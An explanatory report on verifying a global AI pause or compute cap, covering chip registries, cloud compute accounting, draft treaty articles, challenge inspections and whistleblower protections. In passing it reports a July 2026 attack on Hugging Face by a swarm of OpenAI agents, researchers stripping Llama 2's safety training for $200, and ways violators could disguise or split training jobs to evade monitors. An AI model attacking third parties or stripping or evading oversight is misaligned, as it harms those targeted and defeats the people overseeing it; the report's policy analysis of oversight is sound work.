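# How Intrusive Verification of a Global AI Pause or Compute Cap Would Have to Be

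## What has to be checked under a global AI pause or compute cap?

A global AI pause is an agreement among states to stop training AI models beyond a stated level, either for a fixed period or until the parties decide otherwise. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used in one training run, or on the number of AI chips that anyone may keep in one unmonitored place. Neither exists as of December 2026. Most people who want a pause or a cap fear that companies will build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. Under either, a government that restrains its own companies will want evidence that rival governments are doing the same. Gathering that evidence means monitoring chips, buildings, software or people, and how much monitoring it takes depends first on how developers make AI models.

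### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training creates or changes a model by setting those numbers. The training program has the model make predictions about a huge body of text or other data, measures the errors, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce them, and repeats. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

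Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this rule, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Producing one token by inference takes about two FLOP per parameter, or about 800 billion FLOP for this model.

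Analysts usually give a data center's capacity in H100-equivalents, even when it holds other chips. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip built for this kind of arithmetic. It can perform at most about 10¹⁵ of the relevant operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would have needed roughly 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1. Meta used about 16,000, which brings the time down to about ten weeks. The model is far too big for the memory of any single chip, and the chips must exchange their corrections after every step before the next can begin, so developers have generally packed them close together and joined them with very fast links. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, has therefore needed large buildings with large electricity supplies, which is one reason most proposals start from chips.

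Inference and small experiments leave much less of a trace. A single server with eight H100s can run Llama 3.1. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a developer trying to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to detect.

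### Four different limits

People who talk about slowing AI down may have any of four rules in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Under a full pause, the parties must show that nobody is training a model above the agreed level. Some versions also ban research that would let developers get more out of the same chips, so verification has to cover small experiments as well as large training runs.

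A cap on training runs allows work below a ceiling on total FLOP, and that total builds up over weeks or months. An inspector therefore needs to know how long chips have worked on the same model, and whether the developer has split one large run into several that look small. The inspector can learn little of this from seeing the chips running today.

A cap on unmonitored chips limits how many chips anyone can hold in one place without reporting what they use them for. Anyone who holds more must declare the site and accept monitoring. The published draft treaties set different limits, and the limit determines how many universities and small firms are exempt from inspection.

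Slowing AI development is different from pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. What would count as enough is still an open question. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, lists several candidates: thresholds for what models can do, the allocation of computing power, or the division of resources between serving current models and developing new ones.

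Pacing may be among the more intrusive of the four for the companies concerned, although it sounds like the mildest, because the evidence lies inside them. Anthropic, for instance, has said it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), and satellites cannot check that. Leicht and Singer describe evaluators with access to internal models, logs, processes and communications channels, which is much more access than counting chips requires. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a different limit, on how smart AI systems may become relative to people. Inspectors would then have to test the models themselves, and Scher thinks nobody can yet put a reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

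The choice among these rules also determines whom the evidence must convince. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that domestic pacing is unlikely to be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If this is right, the evidence must convince a rival government that has strong reason to suspect cheating. A national regulator can accept weaker evidence because it can compel its own companies to answer questions.

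### Verification is not enforcement

Scher defines verification broadly as any method that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. Either can happen without the other. Police may close an illegal cluster without any foreign government learning of it, and a foreign inspector may find one without having the power to shut it down.

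The draft agreement that Scher wrote with colleagues in 2025 requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned research but does not specify in detail how. Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. Two governments could therefore accept identical inspections and treat their own citizens very differently, and a treaty with modest verification clauses could still lead to harsh policing at home. Some measures serve both enforcement and verification. For example, requiring certain researchers to work in secured rooms without personal devices makes cheating harder and gives outsiders more reason to believe that nobody is cheating.

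### Known sites, secret sites and three kinds of violator

Verification involves two tasks. The first is to confirm that the chips at known sites are doing permitted work, such as running existing models, and not forbidden work, such as large-scale training. The owners of these sites cooperate with inspectors because they have declared their data centers and want to keep using them. They can supply records, install monitoring equipment and submit code for review.

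The other task is to establish that no secret sites exist. Inspectors have nobody to ask, and no single observation can prove it. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it was thorough. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and thinks it gets worse as AI systems learn to do AI research. For now, a hidden project needs both chips and scarce human experts, who can talk or defect. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only chips and a capable enough model.

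Monitoring declared data centers and searching for undeclared ones are each worth little alone. Even perfect monitoring of declared sites is weak evidence of compliance if a large share of the world's chips was never registered. But good monitoring of those sites makes a small secret data center less useful, because its owner cannot easily use the large declared clusters to scale up what it discovers. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code on monitored clusters for undisclosed methods, which may come from illicit research.

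How hard each task is depends on who might be cheating. Scher's paper considers three kinds of violator.

The most capable violator is a covert state project, something like a Manhattan Project for AI. Its staff are very good at security, it may have its own hidden data centers, and the verifying authority may not know the project exists. Domestic police are no help because the government that would normally enforce the rules is breaking them. Other states have to rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers (Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum) and a right to inspect suspicious places at short notice.

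Established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek are easy to find, and they already have the experts and the chips. But they mostly obey the law, and under a halt they could still do legitimate business by serving existing models. They therefore seem more likely to drift into prohibited work where the rules are unclear than to build a secret facility. Monitoring them means working inside the company, with resident auditors, automated code review, and checks on what the declared chips are computing.

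Rogue academics and other small groups, perhaps with ideological motives, might also continue the research. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from a wholly new approach. They would have too few chips to reach any likely threshold, and they have no compliance department where an auditor could be placed. Governments would have to rely on criminal law, watch what people publish (some would post their results openly) and try to keep powerful models and methods from spreading. Scher estimates that the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI ranges from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and chip-company employee, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. How intrusive verification has to be depends largely on how much risk from small groups a regime will tolerate.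 If it accepts some risk, it can check a number of people near the lower end of that range, but if it insists on catching every group, there is no obvious limit to how many people it would have to check.

### Five questions about intrusiveness

A verification measure can be intrusive in different ways. A general may object to foreigners walking around a base, a company to competitors learning its methods, and a researcher to strangers reading private messages. It helps to ask separately whom the measure watches, what it reveals, where inspectors may go, who receives the information, and how long the measure lasts. The table rates two measures from opposite ends of the range: a satellite photograph of an electrical substation beside a suspected data center, and monitoring software on an AI researcher's laptop.

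| Question | Satellite photograph of a substation | Monitoring software on a researcher's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it watch? | Low: a site and its owner, no particular person | High: one named individual, and anyone who writes to that person |
| What does it reveal? | Low: equipment that hints at how much power the site can draw | High: potentially every file, command and message on the device |
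| Where may inspectors go? | Low: nowhere, since the camera is in orbit | Medium to high: into the device, and so into the home of anyone who works there |
| Who receives the information? | Variable: one intelligence service, or anybody who buys commercial images | High: outside inspectors, perhaps from a rival state, as well as the employer |
| How long does it last? | Low for one picture, higher if satellites return every week | High: every working day for as long as the rules apply |

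The photograph intrudes little, partly because it reveals little. It may show that a site could power many thousands of chips, but not whether the chips are there, let alone whether they are training a model or running one. The software could produce far better evidence about the laptop's user, but none about an undeclared project.

Design can change some of these ratings. Scher points out that many employers already run similar software on work devices. Giving external inspectors oversight of it would be new. If an automated system read the material and passed on only suspected breaches, inspectors would learn much less about the researcher's ordinary work. The researcher would still be watched all day, and would have to trust that the system did no more than its operators claimed.

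### The politics in December 2026

The idea of a pause goes back at least to a 2023 open letter. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Leaders of several other AI companies also called for a slower pace that month, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to make that possible. Leicht and Singer noted that President Trump had shown no interest and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer suspected that Beijing might shift once Chinese companies saw more evidence of danger in their own models.

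Two official steps followed within weeks, and neither set a limit. The United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. On 29 September, six AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

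On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in "We need to draw a line in the sand" (November 2026). The independent checks could one day grow into the kind of verification a cap needs, but the Compact's announced subjects do not include a cap on training or chips.

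The company leaders have not settled on a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. In a 6 December post quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", though the chances of one were "very low". Anthropic and OpenAI now share data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

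The American public seems more ready to slow AI than its government is. In an AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But no binding international cap on training or chips is in force, and engineers have only begun to build the verification that Amodei's condition requires. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

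## Is computing power a narrow and privacy-friendly thing to monitor?

A frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips as well as ideas, and inspectors can count chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest reply to Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 claim that arms control would be much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison reasoned that inspectors can count warheads, while AI's "major evolutions occur in the minds of human beings." If AI progress depended on ideas alone, anyone verifying a pause would have to watch researchers and read what they write to each other.

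### The case for counting chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power, or "compute", has four useful properties. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because each type of chip has a known speed and memory. Its supply chain is also very concentrated. When they wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, repeats the four properties and adds that frontier AI requires compute.

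The other two technical inputs to an AI model are data and algorithms (the methods a model uses to learn). Both are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The table shows the ratings from Sastry and colleagues, followed by what monitoring each input would involve.

| Input | Rating on the four properties | Whom a monitor would watch | What the monitor would see |
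|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High on all four | Chip makers, resellers, data center owners | Serial numbers, quantities, owners, locations |
| Data | Low on detectability and concentration, medium on the others | Anyone who collects, sells or shares large bodies of text, images or records | The contents, including personal records and confidential documents |
| Algorithms | Low on detectability and excludability, medium on the others | Researchers, programmers and the places where they share code | Code, drafts, messages and unpublished ideas |

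A regime that only counts chips does not need to read anyone's messages. In the registry that Sastry and colleagues sketch, the manufacturer gives each chip an identifier and records the buyer, and every later seller reports the transfer. An inspector can then compare the registry with the chips in a data center. Like a vehicle registry, it would record who owns each chip but not how they use it.

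Monitoring AI computing power would cover few private individuals. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Monitoring only these chips would exclude phones, laptops and game consoles. At 2024 cloud prices, renting enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least $100 million, more than any consumer and nearly any university could afford.

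The range of chips and developers that need monitoring could grow, though. Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming chips, although it would be less efficient. Falling costs also allow more developers to cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would have passed 10²⁶. A regulator that only requires reports can raise its threshold to keep the workload manageable. Raising a cap would allow larger models, so an authority enforcing one would have to police a growing number of firms able to exceed it.

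### Does the size of a training run track danger?

Monitoring computing power is useful only if computing power tracks risk. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that nobody understands well how compute relates to risk, that the link between them keeps shifting, and that compute thresholds written into law are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this argument in its review of treaty verification.

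People can do some dangerous things with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, and Sastry and colleagues worry that a successor could help someone identify new pathogens. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single chip and $200.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, criticize Hooker's paper but concede much of this. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These relationships are loose, so compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as an initial filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it without learning the model's design, and a developer who reduces it while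 using the same methods gets a weaker model. The EU's AI Act uses compute in roughly this way. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP triggers duties such as notification, testing and risk assessment, but not a ban.

A cap relies more heavily on the compute threshold than a filter does, because a run above the threshold is illegal even if the model would have been harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against this use because compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The defense of compute as a filter therefore does not justify a cap, and supporters of a pause need a different argument. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that a crude limit on a measurable input is the pragmatic choice because tests of a finished model cannot account for every risk. Someone who believes that nobody can yet tell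 which large models are safe may accept that a cap will stop some harmless ones. This argument does not address dangerous models trained with less compute than the cap allows.

Training compute is a better proxy for capability among frontier models than across all models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how far training compute, release date and developer explained the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold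 in how efficiently they turned compute into performance, and among the major developers the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

A ceiling on training compute would have removed most of what drove the best models forward, so a cap looks promising as a way to stop the frontier from advancing. It is poorly suited to keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because small models trained under the ceiling will sooner or later have that ability, and inspectors won't be able to tell which ones from FLOP counts.

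### Capability that comes after the main training run

Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute with the six-FLOP rule of thumb, which covers only the main training run. That leaves out much of what developers have done since 2024 to improve their models. OpenAI showed that year that its o1 model did better on a hard mathematics test when the company used more computation for reinforcement learning, which comes after the main run and rewards the model for good answers. The model also did better when it used more computation on each problem.

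Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses the rule of thumb that multiplying inference by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying the main training run by 10^0.7, or roughly five. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference on a problem performs like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, since each of the four factors of ten adds 0.7 to the exponent. The model would comply with a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP while performing like one trained far above it. Many methods stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase, as Ord notes, but developers were quickly raising the point at which this happens.

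Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, usually took about 1 percent as much computation, and developers repeat it so often that measuring each round would be burdensome. Excluding it was reasonable given the practice of the time, but it leaves a growing gap in what gets counted. Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. To apply it, an inspector would need to know how the developer trained the model as well as how much computation the training used.

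A better reply for anyone who wants to keep the monitoring simple is that inference also runs on chips. Serving a frontier model to many users takes thousands of them, and by 2024 inference already used most AI compute. Limiting how many chips anyone may hold unmonitored therefore restrains heavy inference as well as training, whereas a limit on training FLOP restrains only training. A chip limit would do little to stop someone who uses extra inference only on a few important problems. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites, so watching the largest data centers would catch less of it.

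A pause would also be harder to verify if it left existing models in service, because some of the lawful inference filling data centers could help train the next model. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep the best answers and train a new model on them. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeating a similar cycle. The chip count would be the same whether the answers went to paying customers or into a training set, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for.

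### What a cloud provider can see

AI chips can train and run models, render graphics or run scientific simulations. An inspector checking whether chips are being used to train a forbidden model may therefore learn about a company's methods, a customer's data or a military project. Sastry and colleagues call naive monitoring of this kind "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights.

An observer can learn a lot about a computing job without inspecting its code or data, and cloud companies already do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these companies can see, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six providers. A provider normally has the customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, though a determined customer can fake much of that. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how many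 hours, which is very hard to fake. It records how much power the cluster draws and how much traffic passes between its machines, and some providers also record how busy each chip is. By design, it usually cannot keep or inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

A customer's bill alone can rule out a large training run. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the customer cannot have trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model on them, whatever the job was. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It works only if somebody adds up the bills from different providers, since a developer could divide the work among several.

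Telling training from inference takes more information. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside, while a cluster serving customers constantly exchanges data with the internet. In one experiment, software used records of chip activity from more than 3,000 AI jobs to sort them by type of model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that accuracy would be as high in real data centers, and think that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers can also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down. The records do not show which model a customer is running or what data went into it. Some leading developers also own their data centers, so a developer under suspicion may be the one keeping the records.

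A cloud provider's business records can reveal enough about a customer's computing for the provider to act. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defense ministry, and said it had never accessed the ministry's content (Microsoft, 2025). Its own business records supported parts of a report in The Guardian, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. But Microsoft began its review after press reports, which helped it know where to look. The records also included Microsoft's internal emails and messages, so the review still involved reading some people's mail.

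Governments want more from cloud companies. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from renting the AI chips they are not allowed to buy, according to Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026). Such a rule works only if providers know who their customers are, and a customer's identity is the easiest of these records to fake. A bill introduced in June would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

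All these records go to the provider or its own government. Under a global pause, a rival government would want assurance too, and it could use the same information as intelligence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data center's location or capacity could reveal strategic secrets. Sastry and colleagues, who make the strongest case for governing compute, think that monitoring computing jobs across borders is "likely unacceptably intrusive" with 2024 techniques. They hope for technology that would let a foreign inspector learn only whether a job complied. Experts whom the UN board consulted disagreed widely about building such checks into chips, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

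Compute is a narrow thing to monitor if monitoring is limited to counting chips. An authority that records how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are would deal with companies and government agencies, and would not need anyone's messages, code or data. With complete rental records, it could also calculate the maximum amount of training any customer could have done. But if a customer has enough chips to break the rules, the authority needs evidence of how the chips were used to tell whether the customer broke them. Collecting that evidence reveals far more about companies and armed forces than about private citizens, provided the limit is high enough that ordinary people and small laboratories never reach it.

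## What monitoring do the published draft treaties demand?

Small laboratories escape monitoring only if a treaty sets its limits above the computing power they can afford. The most detailed draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets them lower than that. Scher wrote it with three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It contains 15 articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues published the main paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, without the articles. They offer the text as an example for negotiators and call its numbers guesses.

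The draft agreement forbids anyone to develop artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Before a model is trained, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the agreement limits training. If an unauthorized project breaks those limits, the parties must assume it was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to show how much computation the project used, but would not have to prove what its leaders intended.

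### The training limits

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs permission in advance and trains under monitoring. Below 10²² FLOP, developers don't have to report their runs. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, including Llama 3.1, so governments could not recall them but could try to stop people from modifying them heavily.

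These limits are low. Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times as much computation as the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The extra duties in the EU's AI Act start only at 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2024 cloud prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $100 million or more. At the same rate, a run at the MIRI ban's threshold would cost about $1 million, and one at the monitoring threshold about $10,000.

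The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Hobbyists would rarely come near either threshold, but academic research groups would.

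The draft counts more kinds of training than the six-FLOP rule of thumb does, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. A developer therefore could not stay within the training limits by moving most of the work to the stages after the main run. The limits do not cover extra reasoning by a finished model.

The limits also become less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because it was slightly below what near-frontier models needed in August 2025; DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. They estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. By that estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025. The parties would have to cut the limits to about a quarter to restore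 the original margin. The 16 unmonitored H100s would then reach the reduced monitoring threshold in less than two days, and more small laboratories would need inspectors.

### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy and the budget and approve inspections of suspected sites. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations, coordinate the inspectors and maintain the technical rules. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes could widen monitoring, but they would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved them through the Council.

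Other countries would join without a vote, although the Council could invite them into its discussions or add members. Monitoring would also be unequal. A French laboratory planning a monitored run would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, but France would have no right to approve runs in either country. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who holds power over AI, and they expect the two governments to bring in most other states. A smaller country's foreign inspectors would always come from the two powers with the most to gain from seeing its work.

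### What a developer must show before a monitored run

Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Article IV requires the responsible government to send the technical body a report with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff may examine the material at the training site or through a secure channel. The host supervises their access to the data, and that access is logged. The technical body can refuse the run if its staff cannot see enough of the material.

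Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method could indicate banned research. Each must then approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or require changes. Once training begins, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) as well as the finished model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The developer may make small changes during training if the technical body approved them beforehand.

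This reveals far more than a cloud company's business records do. Training data may include medical files, bank records, trade secrets or classified documents. The draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the building. But the technical body does receive the checkpoints, and Article X requires it to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. Article XIII, however, denies governments access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not settle which article prevails, which would matter to a developer in a third country.

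The technical body can exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that it considers safe, unless the Council objects. An exemption may allow a run above the ban's threshold or make approval the default for a run below it. Every other project in the monitored range has to wait for two inspectors to arrive and agree. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, so either power could delay another country's lawful research by not signing off.

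### Challenge inspections and the Council's veto

Article IV depends on developers reporting their runs. Article X provides challenge inspections for secret sites. Any party with credible information about dangerous AI activity may request one. If the Council approves, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they leave, which makes it harder to remove the servers.

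Both the inspected government and the requesting government must accept the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of suitable people. The inspectors may report to the Council only what bears on the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The quota protects governments from harassment, but it also rules out random searches. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to require a declaration, and they would fit in almost any office block, so inspectors would need good information about where to go.

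The approval rule greatly weakens this procedure. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Council, and the draft has no clause excluding the accused from the decision. While the Council has only two members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's, and these are the two countries best able to run a secret project. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections critical because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may expect the other to cheat. They modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

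The veto can be defended because neither power is likely to give a rival an automatic right to enter its military bases, and an agreement without both of them would be nearly worthless. The draft is meant to give each enough assurance while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. Both could still use their own satellites and intelligence services, and inspections of declared data centers wouldn't need a new vote each time. Refusing an inspection would also arouse suspicion, though a government might refuse only because the building housed an unrelated weapons program.

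The draft offers few peaceful ways forward after a refusal. The suspicious government can ask for an explanation, which the other must give within five days. The Council must also approve any formal finding of a violation, and the accused can block that too. Article XII, however, lets any party with credible evidence act alone, starting with measures such as sanctions and going as far as sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. A veto meant to make the agreement less intrusive could therefore leave a worried superpower choosing between doing nothing and a dangerous confrontation.

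Excluding the accused from the vote would solve this problem, but on a Council of two, the accuser would then decide alone. Each superpower could enter the other's secret sites up to 20 times a year on evidence that nobody else had judged sufficient.

### Whistleblowers and asylum

A whistleblower can report a secret project without waiting for the Council. Article X protects people who in good faith provide credible information about a violation, including employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials. It also covers relatives and close associates who help them or face danger because of them. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people or stop them from traveling, and employers cannot enforce nondisclosure agreements against them. The technical body must let people report confidentially and, if they choose, anonymously. Anyone who reveals an informant's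 identity without authorization violates the agreement. The parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other humanitarian protection, supply travel documents and arrange safe transit.

These provisions intrude very little on private life, since they don't require anyone to monitor researchers' laptops, but they are a large concession for governments. The protection covers information given to the coalition or to any party, so an American official could apparently report a hidden American cluster directly to China, and the United States would have promised not to prosecute.

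A government that had built a secret data center would probably break that promise, and it could veto a Council finding that it had. Asylum is more dependable because other governments provide it, but the informant has to get out of the country first. The draft includes no reward for informants. Scher and colleagues say states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect.

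### How the other proposals differ

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same training limits and much of the same wording, but it makes a new international agency responsible for inspections instead of the two leading powers. The agency's council has 15 seats, five of them reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection, even of the United States or China. The inspected government must still accept the individual inspectors, which gives it some room to delay.

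The companion treaty is also easier on developers. A monitored run may go ahead if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days. The agency keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. It then gives the other governments enough information to judge for themselves. Compared with the MIRI draft, this treaty would let inspectors into more places over a government's objections, but rival governments would learn much less about what the inspectors saw. A company worried about industrial espionage might well prefer the companion treaty, while a superpower worried about its military sites would probably prefer the MIRI draft.

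A much shorter 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap uses the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but forbids possessing or using a model above it, as well as developing one. Every downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 would be illegal, and a government enforcing the rule would have to search for files on private computers. The draft provides almost no means of doing this. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over an international agency and access for independent evaluators. Models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would come under national regulation.

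In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a different kind of plan. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan, known as Plan A, lets AI development continue under rules that the two governments enforce together. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal.

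Under Plan A, the two governments would locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centers. Each could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for monitoring those sites is one to two years away. According to the same blog's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centers would all have to register with the government and accept inspection, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either country could halt the chips in the data centers at any time. A suspicious government could then stop the computing at a known site, though not at an undiscovered cluster, without entering the building or attacking it. The MIRI draft does not guarantee governments that ability.

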